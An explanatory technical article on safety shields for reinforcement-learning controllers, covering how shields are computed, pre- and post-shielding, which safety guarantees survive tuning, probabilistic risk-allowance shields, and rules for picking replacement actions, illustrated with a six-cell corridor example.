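# Optimising a shielded controller: what can be tuned after shielding and what safety survives

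## What a shield does and what can be tuned once it is in place

A shield sits between a controller and the system it steers, and blocks actions that could lead to a forbidden state, such as a collision or an overflowing tank. Engineers compute the shield from a model of the environment. The controller is usually produced by machine learning and is often too complicated to verify directly. A shield removes the need to verify it, but performance can suffer because the shield may override a decision on which the controller's later decisions depended. Operators therefore continue to optimise the system after adding the shield, and how safe the result is depends on which part they change.

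### Controllers that learn from reward

The usual setting is reinforcement learning. At each time step the controller observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. (Many control papers minimise a cost instead, which is the same thing with the sign reversed.) The rule that picks an action in each state is the policy, and "policy" and "controller" are interchangeable words here. The standard model of the environment is a Markov decision process, or MDP: a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state given the present state and action, and a reward. Nothing earlier than the present state and action affects what happens next. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

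$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, normally a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Many algorithms get there by learning Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the policy's estimate of the long-run return from taking that action there, and the simplest policy picks whichever action has the highest one.

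Subtracting a large penalty whenever such a controller enters a forbidden state discourages accidents but does not rule them out. Suppose a shortcut earns one extra point per use and ends in a crash once in 10,000 tries, and the penalty for a crash is 1,000 points. The expected loss is 0.1 points against a gain of 1, so the policy with the highest return takes the shortcut every time. A penalty of 20,000 points would make the expected loss larger than the gain, but the learner has to estimate the crash rate from experience. After 1,000 tries, there is about a 90% chance that it has not seen a single crash.

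In experiments, penalising unsafe outcomes has not been enough to make a learned controller safe. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) trained a controller to keep a ball bouncing, with a penalty of 1 for each hit and 1,000 for letting the ball stop. The learned policy needed few hits, about 48 in two minutes, but it was not safe. The same group, at Aalborg University, then varied the penalty from 0 to 1,000 on five control problems, including a car following another car and an industrial oil pump. Higher penalties improved safety but did not guarantee it. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) trained a learner in a grid world with slippery tiles beside lava, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into the lava. Without a shield, the learner reached a reasonable reward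 but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

Penalties sometimes teach a learner to avoid unsafe behaviour. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), an unshielded learner flew a simulated delivery drone past a hostile drone and eventually learned to avoid collisions. It had to collide to learn this, so the same training would be no use on a real drone.

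### How a shield is computed

Shields began in hardware design. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed attaching a small circuit to a design too complex to verify, such as a traffic-light controller. The circuit would correct the design's output only when the design was about to break a critical rule, such as "never green on both roads". *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017; conference version 2018) applied the idea to learned controllers.

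The computation ignores reward. It also throws away the probabilities in the MDP and keeps only the list of outcomes that are possible after each action. That turns the model into a game: the controller picks an action, then an opponent, standing for the environment, picks whichever possible outcome does the most harm. The controller wins if play never enters a forbidden state. To solve the game:

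1. Start with the set of forbidden states.
2. Add every state in which, whatever the controller does, the opponent can force play into the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until a pass adds nothing.

The states left over form the safe region, from which some choice of actions avoids every forbidden state for ever, whatever the environment does. In symbols, with $D_0$ the forbidden states and $\mathrm{Post}(s,a)$ the possible next states after action $a$ in state $s$,

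$$D_{i+1} = D_i \cup \{\, s : \text{for every } a,\ \mathrm{Post}(s,a) \cap D_i \neq \emptyset \,\}.$$

Let $D$ be the set at which this sequence stops growing, which the game-theory literature calls the attractor of the unsafe states. The safe region $W$ is everything outside $D$, and the shield allows action $a$ in state $s$ exactly when $\mathrm{Post}(s,a)$ lies wholly inside $W$. In a finite game the sequence always stops, as *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) notes, and the running time grows linearly with the size of the game graph.

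A six-cell corridor is enough to show how a shield works. A wall closes the corridor at cell 1, and cell 6 is a pit. At each step, a robot can move one cell left, stay, or move one cell right. A draught may then push it right by up to one cell if it started the step in cells 1 to 3, or by up to two if it started in cells 4 or 5.

| Cell | Left can end in | Stay can end in | Right can end in | Result | Allowed actions |
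|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 2, 3 | safe | left, stay, right |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 2, 3 | 3, 4 | safe | left, stay |
| 3 | 2, 3 | 3, 4 | 4, 5 | safe | left |
| 4 | 3, 4, 5 | 4, 5, 6 | 5, 6 | added in pass 2 | none |
| 5 | 4, 5, 6 | 5, 6 | 6 | added in pass 1 | none |
| 6 | – | – | – | forbidden | none |

The first pass adds cell 5, because every action there can end in the pit. It does not add cell 4, where moving left cannot reach the pit in one step. The second pass adds cell 4, because moving left can end in cell 5, which is now in the set. The third pass adds nothing, because from cell 3 the robot can go left and land in 2 or 3, neither of which is in the set. So the safe region is cells 1 to 3, and the shield blocks "right" in cell 2 although the pit is four cells away.

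This kind of planning ahead separates a shield from an emergency stop. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a 100-litre water tank whose valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and must hold each setting for at least three seconds. Their shield blocks the valve from opening once the level is above 93 litres, since three seconds of inflow with no outflow could add six litres. This works only if the state includes everything that safety depends on. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) point out in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* that whether a car one metre from a wall is safe depends on its speed, so a model that records only position will produce the wrong shield. Their shield stores recent positions and uses them to work out speed and acceleration.

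The table describes the most permissive shield for the corridor, which allows every action that keeps the robot in the safe region and blocks the rest. A shield that allowed only "left" would be just as safe, but the robot would move to the walled end of the corridor and stay there. A more permissive shield leaves more room for tuning because an optimiser can choose only among the allowed actions. In the master's thesis *Shielded AI for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt (2022) prefers the most permissive shield for this reason.

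Treating the environment as an opponent can make a shield too restrictive. The shield would forbid cells 4 and 5 even if the draught blew at full strength only once in a million steps, so some shields accept a small probability of failure instead. The guarantee also covers only behaviour that the model includes. If the real draught can push the robot three cells, the table is wrong and the shield built on it does not protect against that push.

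Most physical systems have continuous states. One way to shield them is to divide the state space into small boxes and play the game on the boxes. Brorholt and colleagues needed about 900,000 boxes for the bouncing ball at one resolution and 3.6 million at a finer one. They estimated the possible moves between boxes from simulated samples, so their shields have strong statistical evidence behind them but no proof. Control engineers more often work on the continuous system directly and call the component a safety filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines a perfect filter as one that changes an action if and only if the action could take the system out of the largest safe region, which closely matches the corridor. Practical filters approximate this. The one in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a study of robot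 policies, searches for a certified action close to the proposed one and switches to a learned fallback policy if the search fails.

### Pre-shielding and post-shielding

A shield can act before or after the policy chooses an action. In pre-shielding, the shield gives the policy a list of allowed actions, and the policy picks one. In post-shielding, the policy can propose any action. The shield passes the proposal through if it is allowed and otherwise executes a replacement, which counts as one intervention. In cell 2 of the corridor, a pre-shielded policy chooses between "left" and "stay", while a post-shielded policy may also propose "right", which the shield replaces with another action.

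The practical difference is mostly in how the shield connects to the learning algorithm. Pre-shielding needs an algorithm that accepts a list of permitted actions as an extra input, and several common ones have versions that do. Post-shielding works with any algorithm, and also with a policy that has finished learning.

The literature uses "post-shielding" in two senses, and confusing them leads to wrong conclusions. Alshiekh and colleagues named their two arrangements, "preemptive" and "post-posed", after where the shield sits, and used both during training. Pranger and Könighofer keep that sense, and their software library offers a wrapper of each kind, either of which can be on while the policy learns. The Aalborg group names the arrangements after when the shield arrives. Brorholt speaks of pre-shielding if the policy trained under the shield's restrictions and of post-shielding if it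 trained without them. A shield may be added late because the policy comes from a third party or because the safety concern arises after expensive training is over.

When Brorholt and colleagues report that pre-shielded controllers outperform post-shielded ones, they are comparing policies trained with the shield on against policies shielded only after training. Their result does not show that giving the agent a list of allowed actions works better than replacing its unsafe actions when both kinds of shield are active during training. Using the terms for the shield's position is the older convention and the more useful one, since a writer can add "after training" when the timing matters. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) roughly follows this convention. It calls its shield post-posed, says that such shields can be used in training or in deployment, and states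 that its own is for deployment.

### Four meanings of tuning after shielding

Suppose the corridor robot earns a reward at each step equal to the number of the cell it stands in, so further right is better, and its crude policy proposes "right" everywhere. This policy is safe behind a post-shield. One might try to improve it in four different ways.

The lightest form of tuning is to choose better replacement actions without changing the policy or the shield. When the shield blocks "right" in cell 2, it can execute "left" or "stay" instead, but in cell 3 it can only execute "left". If the draught pushes the robot one cell in half of all steps, the robot's long-run average position is 2.0 with "left" as the replacement in cell 2 and 2.5 with "stay". Brorholt and colleagues call this step post-optimization, though the term fits any optimisation for performance that comes after shielding. The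 choice affects performance but not safety, because the shield already allows every candidate action. The possible gain depends on how often the shield intervenes when more than one safe action is available.

Training the policy further with the shield on can also change what the policy does in states where the shield never intervenes. This brings no gain in the corridor, where "right" in cell 1, "stay" in cell 2 and "left" in cell 3 is already the best behaviour the shield permits. In a larger problem, the policy might learn a route that avoids the blocked actions. *Turning Safety into Competence* uses the same filter in training and in deployment so that the policy learns to "cooperate with the filter" and avoid needless overrides. Oh and colleagues cite earlier control studies in which policies that did not account for their filter kept proposing unsafe actions, which made the system oscillate.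 Training with the shield on may find the best policy the shield allows, or it may end with a worse one because the replaced actions distort learning.

Altering the shield changes the set of allowed actions, which puts the safety guarantee at risk because the proof for the old set does not cover the new actions. Someone who wants the robot further to the right might allow "right" in cell 2, on the grounds that strong draughts are rare. Three full-strength pushes in a row would then carry it from cell 2 to 4, to 5 and into the pit, even if it tried to go left after the first. Other alterations are less of a gamble because they follow evidence. In Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the transition probabilities are unknown at the start, and the method recomputes the shield as the estimates improve, so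 a shield that may begin cautious can later allow more actions.

Finally, a designer may want to train a policy that will run safely without the shield, perhaps because the shield is too large to ship with the product. The crude policy in the corridor earns as much as any policy can when the shield replaces its action in cell 2 with "stay", but without the shield it walks into the pit within five steps. More training on the same reward may not fix this, because under the shield, proposing "right" in cell 2 has the same consequences as proposing "stay". Penalising blocked proposals gives the learner a reason to change, but Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the final policy can still take unsafe actions, and they keep the shield on after learning.

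## Which safety guarantees survive tuning under a fixed shield

If the shield stays fixed while an optimiser tunes the policy or the choice of replacement actions, whether the result is still safe depends on what the shield guaranteed. A guarantee that the system never enters a forbidden state holds for every policy, so no optimiser can break it. Many shields have other aims, such as eventually reaching a goal or keeping the probability of failure low. A tuned policy can obey some of these shields at every step and still violate the specification.

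### Why an absolute guarantee covers every policy

The proof is an induction over time steps, with $W$ for the safe region and $\mathrm{Post}(s,a)$ for the possible next states, as before.

1. The run starts in a state $s_0$ in $W$.
2. Suppose the state $s_t$ at step $t$ is in $W$. At least one action is available there, because the computation of the shield would otherwise have removed $s_t$ from $W$. The controller executes some allowed action $a_t$. The next state $s_{t+1}$ belongs to $\mathrm{Post}(s_t,a_t)$, which lies in $W$ because the shield allows $a_t$.
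3. So the state is in $W$ at every step, and $W$ contains no forbidden state.

The safety guarantee holds however the controller picks among the allowed actions. The controller may follow Q-values, choose at random or switch to a different rule halfway through a run. In cell 2 of the corridor, "left" and "stay" both keep the robot in cells 1 to 3, so any mixture of the two keeps it out of the pit. The guarantee therefore covers any choice of replacement action, any amount of further training, and all the half-trained policies run during that training. Even if a mistake in the reward function ruins performance, the system still cannot enter a forbidden state.

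The same argument works for continuous systems whose state space is divided into boxes. Brorholt and colleagues prove that a controller can take any action the shield allows in the box containing the current state and stay safe, provided that the list of possible moves between boxes is complete.

The most permissive absolute shield also never alters a policy that is already safe. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) restate this result, originally from Alshiekh and colleagues, in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. The best safe policy therefore remains available to the optimiser, even if a particular learning algorithm fails to find it.

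### The conditions behind the proof

The proof relies on five conditions, and the corridor robot can end up in the pit if any one of them fails.

The safety guarantee requires the run to start in the safe region. If the robot starts in cell 4, the shield has no action it can allow. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a fallback, such as braking, landing or taking the safest action available. In cell 4 the sensible fallback is "left", which may bring the robot back to cell 3. But two full-strength pushes in a row would carry it to cell 5 and then into the pit.

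The safety guarantee also requires the robot to execute the shield's output unchanged at every step. Suppose an engineer adds a smoothing stage after the shield to reduce wear on the motor, and this stage turns "left" into "stay" whenever the previous action was "right". The robot moves right from cell 1, which the shield allows, and the draught pushes it on to cell 3. The shield now outputs "left", but the smoothing stage changes this to "stay", and the robot can drift into cell 4.

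The safety guarantee requires the shield to receive the true state. If the position sensor reads one cell too low, a robot in cell 3 appears to be in cell 2, where "stay" is allowed, and it can again drift into cell 4. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a vehicle with a vision system. A shield can keep the vehicle out of every state marked "collision", but it cannot ensure that the cameras classify an object correctly. Designers can allow for known sensor errors by permitting only actions that are safe in every state consistent with the reading. If the sensor may be off by one cell, only "left" is allowed for a reading of 2.

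The fourth condition is that the shield stays fixed. Switching to another shield, even a stricter one, is safe only if the current state is in the new shield's safe region. For example, a second shield for the corridor could confine the robot to cells 1 and 2 by allowing "left" and "stay" in cell 1 and only "left" in cell 2. Each shield is safe on its own, but if an operator switches to the stricter one while the robot is in cell 3, the new shield allows no action there, and a fallback of "stay" could let the robot drift into cell 4.

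Finally, the model must include everything the environment can do. The sampling that Brorholt and colleagues used can miss rare moves. At the coarser of their two resolutions for the bouncing ball, a shield built from two sample points per dimension allowed at least one unsafe run in a test of up to a million runs. With four points per dimension, they found none in a million. They tested with a policy that acted at random, because a trained policy might avoid danger most of the time and seldom need the shield to intervene.

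None of the five conditions involves the reward or the policy, so tuning the policy cannot break them directly. But tuning can change which states the system visits. A policy that gets more reward by operating near the edge of the safe region will encounter a sensor error or a gap in the model there sooner than a cautious policy, so the absence of safety violations before tuning is only weak evidence that there will be none afterwards.

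### Goals that the system must eventually reach

The induction does not work for a requirement such as "eventually reach the goal". For example, suppose a warehouse robot drives on a loop of four cells, with a depot that opens off one of them. The robot must eventually enter the depot, and a shield blocks any action that would make the depot unreachable, such as driving down a one-way ramp. The robot earns a point per lap for scanning the shelves. Under the policy with the highest return, it circles the loop for ever and never enters the depot. The shield does not prevent this, because the depot is still reachable after every step.

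Induction proves that the depot is reachable at every step under this shield, but it does not prove that the robot arrives. Proving arrival would require a quantity that decreases as the robot moves, such as the number of steps left, and the shield does not enforce such a decrease.

Computer scientists call such requirements liveness properties. Könighofer and colleagues describe them as properties whose violation cannot be detected from any finite record of a run. After a million laps, the robot might still turn into the depot on the next one. For the same reason, there is no most permissive shield. A shield that forces the robot into the depot after ten laps is correct, as is one that does so after any other fixed number. But a shield that allowed everything that any of these shields allows would let the robot circle forever.

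The simplest remedy is to add a deadline. "Reach the target within 30 minutes" is a safety property because any violation can be detected by the 30-minute mark. If the state includes the time left, the original proof applies, though the tuned controller may still circle for as long as it has enough time to reach the depot.

Könighofer and colleagues also mention that if the agent keeps taking occasional random actions, as many learners do to explore, it will eventually enter the depot by chance. Tuning can undermine this assumption, because engineers often switch off exploration once the policy is good enough to deploy.

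Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, built a shield that enforces eventual goals on a finished policy that gives each action a probability. The shield uses the history of the run to determine what progress towards the goal is still needed, and raises the probability of actions that make that progress. A parameter sets how strongly it does so, and operators can change it while the system runs. The method needs only the graph of possible moves, without their probabilities or rewards. In tests with a simulated factory robot, the parameter determined how often the robot visited the cells it had to keep returning to. Anand and colleagues also prove that a weak enough setting brings the expected reward as close as desired to the unshielded optimum, provided that the robot can get from every state in the region where the goal is achievable to every other state in that region.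 This condition rules out a depot that the robot can never leave, because the first visit would permanently end the scanning.

### Limits on the probability of failure

A probabilistic shield allows a probability of failure up to a threshold $\varepsilon$ when an absolute shield would be too restrictive. Designers often apply this threshold to a fixed number of steps, such as the length of a mission, because even a very unlikely event will eventually happen if the system runs forever.

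Könighofer and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a four-step run. At each step the agent chooses between action A, which is harmless, and action B, which leads to a forbidden state with probability 0.1. The total risk must not exceed 0.1, so a policy meets the limit if it takes B at most once.

The probabilistic shield that they describe judges an action by the best possible continuation. Let $\beta(s)$ be the lowest probability of failure that any policy can achieve from state $s$, with $\beta(s)=1$ if $s$ is forbidden. The shield allows action $a$ in state $s$ when

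$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\beta(s') \le \varepsilon .$$

In the example, $\beta$ is 0 in every state that is not forbidden, because the agent can always take A from then on. Action B therefore scores $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0 = 0.1$ and passes. It passes at each of the next three steps for the same reason. A policy that always takes B obeys the shield but fails with probability $1 - 0.9^4 \approx 0.34$ over the four steps, more than three times the limit. Over 20 steps, the probability would be 0.88.

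The shield's calculation assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible after the current step, but nothing forces it to. An absolute shield also relies on a safe continuation existing, but under it each step adds zero risk, so the total risk stays at zero.

An optimiser has every reason to exploit this gap. Suppose A pays 1 point, B pays somewhat more, and a failure ends the run, so that the agent loses whatever it would have earned afterwards. Working backwards from the last step gives the policy with the highest expected reward:

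| Extra pay for B | Times the best policy takes B | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| up to 11% | 1 | 0.10 |
| 11% to 23% | 2 | 0.19 |
| 23% to 37% | 3 | 0.27 |
| above 37% | 4 | 0.34 |

B becomes the agent's best choice at the end of the run before it does at earlier steps, because the agent has least to lose there. If a failure lost the agent no reward, any extra reward for B would make it the best choice at every step. A penalty for failure raises these figures, but designers may leave it out because they have a shield. Könighofer and colleagues list a simpler reward function as an advantage of shielding, since the agent need not learn what the shield enforces. Leaving out the penalty is sound with an absolute shield, but with a shield that checks each step separately, it removes the main thing that discouraged the agent from taking the risk repeatedly.

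Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but still prefer the design, because stricter designs tend to be cautious and hard to compute, and because banning every risky action can leave no action at all in other models. The weakness appeared when Heck and colleagues tested a related shield, which blocks an action if it raises the lowest achievable probability of failure by more than a set margin. In a power-management model with a limit of 1%, a reward-seeking policy failed with probability 47.9% both with and without the shield, because the shield allowed every action the policy proposed.

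### Counting the risk already taken

One remedy is to allow B only if the agent has not used it before. Könighofer and colleagues associate this approach with permissive policies, which list several allowed actions per state and guarantee that every policy that keeps to the list meets the limit. An optimiser can then choose freely among the allowed actions, as it could under the absolute proof.

*Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015) shows how to compute such lists. The designer sets a penalty for leaving out each action, and a solver looks for the list with the lowest total penalty among those that guarantee the limit. These lists depend only on the present state. In the four-step example, such a list can offer B in only one of the four states, fixed in advance, whereas a list that also took earlier steps into account could let the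 agent use B once at a moment of its choice. The paper also proves that lists the system draws at random can be more permissive. In the example, a random list could offer B about 26% of the time in every state, since $1-(1-0.1\times 0.26)^4$ is about 0.1.

The same method can protect performance. In a model of an investor in a futures market, Dräger and colleagues computed a list that guaranteed 90% of the highest achievable expected profit. After buying shares immediately, the investor could choose freely and still expect at least that much profit. Someone tuning for a second objective could use such a list to limit the loss on the first.

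The drawback is that the computation is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. For a model with about 97,000 states, finding a single good policy took 0.83 seconds and finding the best list took 3.84 seconds with the faster of two solvers. The slower one needed at least three minutes. In a larger version of the investor model, with about 22,000 states, a single policy took 2.2 seconds and the list took 209 seconds, and the slower solver found no optimal list within five minutes.

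Permissive policies limit the risk of the whole run, as seen from the start. Taking B once uses up the full 0.1, and any later risk would push the total above the limit, so later risky actions are blocked even if the agent survived B. Könighofer and colleagues object to blocking actions because of past risks. The ban can look arbitrary because an agent that has survived B is in exactly the same position as one that took A.

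Counting risk along the run is enough in the four-step example, where there is only one way to survive each step, but not when chance can send the system down different branches. For example, suppose a robot reaches a fork where chance sends it left or right with equal probability. On each side it can choose a safe road or a road that always ends in failure, and the limit on the probability of failure is 0.5. A policy that takes the bad road on only one side, whether left or right, fails half the time, which is acceptable, but a policy that takes it on both sides always fails.

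Heck and colleagues prove that, for any limit on the probability of failure strictly between 0 and 1, there are models in which no shield can both keep every policy within the limit and leave every acceptable policy alone. In their example, a robot can end up on the left or the right, and each side has a bad road. When the robot heads for the bad road on the left, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done on the right. If the shield blocks the robot, it interferes with policies that take the bad road only on the left, which are acceptable. If it allows the bad road on both sides, it permits a policy that is certain to fail. With an absolute guarantee, the most permissive shield meets both requirements. With a probabilistic guarantee, somebody has to decide where to allow risk, and this decision affects how much reward an optimiser can obtain.

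### Shields that carry a risk allowance

The policy itself can make that decision if it has to declare it in advance. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a number $q$ to the state, which is the risk the agent may still take. It starts at $\varepsilon$. At each step the policy chooses a probability $x_a$ for each action $a$ and an allowance $q'(s')$ for each possible next state $s'$. The shield accepts only choices that satisfy two conditions:

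$$\sum_a x_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,q'(s') \le q \qquad\text{and}\qquad q'(s') \ge \beta(s') \text{ for every } s'.$$

The left-hand condition prevents the agent from handing out more allowance, on average, than it has. The right-hand condition ensures that each next state receives an allowance at least as large as the unavoidable risk there, which is 1 for a forbidden state.

In the four-step example, the agent starts with an allowance of $q = 0.1$. If it takes B, the forbidden state needs an allowance of 1, so $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9\,q' \le 0.1$. This leaves $q' = 0$, and the agent has to take A from then on. If it takes A, it keeps the full 0.1 for later. With a limit of 0.2, the agent could take B and continue with an allowance of 0.111. It could then take B again, which would leave 0.012, and at the third step it could take B with a probability of about 12%, bringing its total risk to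 exactly 0.2.

These rules make an induction possible again. The average allowance never rises from one step to the next, and a run that has failed carries an allowance of 1. The probability of having failed by step $t$ is therefore at most the average allowance at that step:

$$\Pr(\text{failed by step } t) \le \mathbb{E}[q_t] \le q_0 = \varepsilon .$$

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove the corresponding theorem for every policy that chooses actions based on the current state and allowance. The guarantee holds during and after training and does not depend on the reward.

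They also prove that little or no reward is lost. If the shield uses the exact values of $\beta$, the best policy under the shield is as good as any policy that meets the limit. If it uses upper bounds instead, the reward approaches that optimum as the bounds tighten, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below the limit. This does not contradict the result of Heck and colleagues, because the shield now has the information it lacked at the fork. To take the bad road on the left, a policy has to assign an allowance of 1 to the left and 0 to the right before chance determines which way it goes.

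The main assumption is that the designer knows the transition probabilities of everything that affects safety. The shield also needs values of $\beta$ that are never too low. Value iteration, the usual way to compute them, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early can give a dangerous underestimate. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore used a variant that also supplies an upper bound.

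The experiments covered a media-streaming task, four grid worlds and a version of the game Pac-Man, with limits between 0.1% and 5%. The Pac-Man model had more than 100,000 states even without the coins, which do not affect safety. The shielded learner stayed within the limit throughout training in every task. It also earned clearly more reward than two standard algorithms that learn under a cost constraint without a shield, neither of which optimised the reward in every task. In most tasks, learning was slightly slower than without any safety measure. It was much slower in two, where the agent had to cross a bridge or walk around lava while an unsafe learner could go straight through.

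Adding this kind of shield after training takes more work than adding an ordinary post-shield. The policy has to read the current allowance and choose the next ones, which a policy trained without allowances cannot do. The engineer must therefore retrain it in the extended model or add a component that makes these choices. After that, the engineer can tune the policy as freely as under an absolute shield.

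*SC2* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2026) extended the idea to specifications that contain one probability inside another. One example requires that, with probability at least 0.9, the agent always stays in states from which it has at least a 60% chance of avoiding danger for ever. In practice, a state below 60% might be one where a human should take over. The state now carries a separate number for each such probability, and the safety and optimality theorems still hold. Another theorem covers random mixtures of shielded policies, which matters because learning algorithms explore by sampling from a distribution. The method again needs a model. Agents learned under these specifications in experiments on four tasks, which again included Pac-Man. The paper reported only the reward and did not compare the method with others.

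*ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) is a version that does not need a known model. It limits the expected total cost of a run, using a learned estimate of the lowest cost achievable after each action. When a proposed choice would exceed the allowance, the shield mixes in just enough of the action it estimates to be safest. The guarantee is weaker than with a known model because the bound on the cost depends on how accurate the learned estimate is. The optimality result holds only for environments without randomness. Anyone who tunes such a system has to check the estimate as well as the policy, especially if training continues to change both.

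### Shielding a policy that cannot declare its risks

For policies that do not handle allowances, Heck and colleagues instead build a shield from logs of the policy's choices. Their method starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then goes through the log. It adds each recorded choice, together with the history that led to it, if the worst policy that the enlarged shield would allow still meets the limit. At the fork, the method adds whichever bad road appears first in the log and rejects the other.

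The resulting shield is safe for any policy, but the risks it allows depend on the order of the log. A log recorded before tuning can use up the permitted risk on choices the old policy tended to make, so the shield later blocks more beneficial risks that the tuned policy would otherwise take. The engineer can build a new shield from a fresh log, or let the method extend the shield while the system runs.

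In the second case the shield may change only between runs. Heck and colleagues prove that updating it at every step can be unsafe, even if every version of the shield is safe. In the fork example, if the robot goes left and proposes the bad road, the shield allows it at once because the total risk is still only 0.5. If chance had sent the robot right, the shield would have allowed the bad road there for the same reason. A policy that always proposes the bad road could therefore take it on both sides and would fail every time. If the shield changes only between runs, it blocks both bad roads in the first run and can open at most one of them afterwards.

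For a reward-seeking policy in the smaller of two drone-delivery models, with a limit of 20%, Heck and colleagues obtained these results:

| Shield | Probability of failure | Share of proposed actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| none | 24.0% | all |
| absolute | 0.0% | 20.7% |
| fixed margin at each step | 24.0% | all |
| built from logs | 20.0% | 65.6% |
| extended between runs | 16.0% | 53.8% |

The two constructed shields stayed within the limit and allowed far more actions than the absolute shield, but they were slower and used more memory. In this model, the one extended between runs answered about 700 queries a second and used more than 400 megabytes, compared with 2,700 queries a second and about two megabytes for the absolute shield.

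The benefit depended on the policy. When the drone acted at random, the shield built from logs allowed 72.2% of actions, no more than the absolute shield, probably because random behaviour seldom repeats a history in the log. A variant that uses only the present state instead of the history allowed 81.2% of actions under the random policy, with a failure probability of 2.7%, but only 23.9% under the reward-seeking policy.

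## Choosing better replacement actions while leaving the policy alone

Many definitions of a shield don't specify which safe action replaces a blocked one. Alshiekh and colleagues allow any safe replacement, provided it is always the same in the same situation. Cano and colleagues define a post-shield as a function that returns a set of permitted actions, so something else has to pick one.

Under an absolute shield, the choice of replacement action affects only performance. If the shield instead limits risk one step at a time, a rule that chooses replacements for performance can pick the riskiest permitted action every time and push the total risk above the limit, as in the four-step example.

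### Six rules for picking a replacement

Write $\pi(s)$ for the action that the policy proposes in state $s$ and $A(s)$ for the set of actions that the shield allows there. The common rules are:

| Rule | Action executed when the shield blocks $\pi(s)$ | What the rule needs |
|---|---|---|
| uniform random | any action in $A(s)$, each with equal probability | a list of the safe actions |
| fixed fallback | one safe action set in advance for that state, such as braking | a single safe action |
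| closest to the proposal | the action in $A(s)$ at the smallest distance from $\pi(s)$ | a measure of distance between actions |
| highest Q-value | the action in $A(s)$ with the highest $Q(s,a)$ | the policy's Q-values |
| lowest expected cost | the action in $A(s)$ with the lowest expected cost over the rest of the run | a model or simulator |
| fewest interventions | the action in $A(s)$ with the fewest expected interventions over the rest of the run | a model or simulator |

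To apply the lowest-cost rule, the engineer has to work out what will happen after the replacement, when the same policy and the same shield are back in control. Let $c(s,a,s')$ be the cost of one step and $J(s)$ the lowest expected cost from state $s$ to the end of the run. If the shield allows $\pi(s)$, there is nothing to decide:

$$J(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,\pi(s))\,\bigl[c(s,\pi(s),s') + J(s')\bigr].$$

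If the shield blocks $\pi(s)$, the rule picks the action that attains the minimum in

$$J(s) = \min_{a \in A(s)} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[c(s,a,s') + J(s')\bigr].$$

The same equations apply to the fewest-interventions rule, with a penalty of 1 for each step on which the shield blocks the proposal and 0 for all others. Both cases give an ordinary MDP in which the replacements are the only decisions, so a standard learning algorithm can solve it.

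The highest-Q rule is similar to the lowest-cost rule, but it can choose a worse action if the policy trained without the shield, because the Q-values then don't account for the shield blocking later actions. Suppose a robot can replace a blocked action with X or Y. X has a Q-value of 10 because the policy would follow it with a shortcut worth 10 points, but the shield will block the shortcut too, and the robot will earn only 2. After Y, it earns 5 with or without the shield. The highest-Q rule picks X, and the lowest-cost rule, with reward counted as negative cost, picks Y.

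The highest-Q rule is attractive because it needs no further computation. The controller in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses Q-learning, so the shield can pick the allowed action with the highest Q-value. For policies without Q-values, Alshiekh and colleagues let the policy output a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the first safe one. If every action on the list is unsafe, the shield needs another rule.

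In one grid world, a learner that ranked three actions and received no penalty for blocked ones found the optimal path, while learners that proposed a single action did not. Ranking three actions also let the learner update its estimates for up to four actions after a blocked proposal, so better replacements may explain only part of the difference.

Control engineers often prefer the safe action closest to the proposal, a method they call projection. It suits steering angles and motor speeds, where distance has an obvious meaning, better than it suits a set of unrelated actions. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveys and benchmarks methods with hard safety guarantees and reports two problems with projection. The closest safe action usually lies on the edge of the safe set, which tends to leave fewer safe actions at the next step, so a few unsafe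 proposals in a row can leave almost none. Small numerical errors can also leave the search for the closest action without a solution. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets a time limit for slow searches. If the optimiser has not found the closest action by then, the shield executes any safe action that a simpler solver supplies.

The rules can conflict in the corridor robot example. With the same reward, draught and crude policy as before, the choice of rule matters only in cell 2, where the shield can execute "left" or "stay".

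| Rule | Replacement in cell 2 | Average reward per step | Steps with an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| uniform random | "left" or "stay" | 2.25 | 87.5% |
| fixed fallback of "left" | "left" | 2.0 | 75% |
| closest to the proposal | "stay" | 2.5 | 100% |
| highest Q-value, if "stay" ranks above "left" | "stay" | 2.5 | 100% |
| lowest cost (highest reward) | "stay" | 2.5 | 100% |
| fewest interventions | "left" | 2.0 | 75% |

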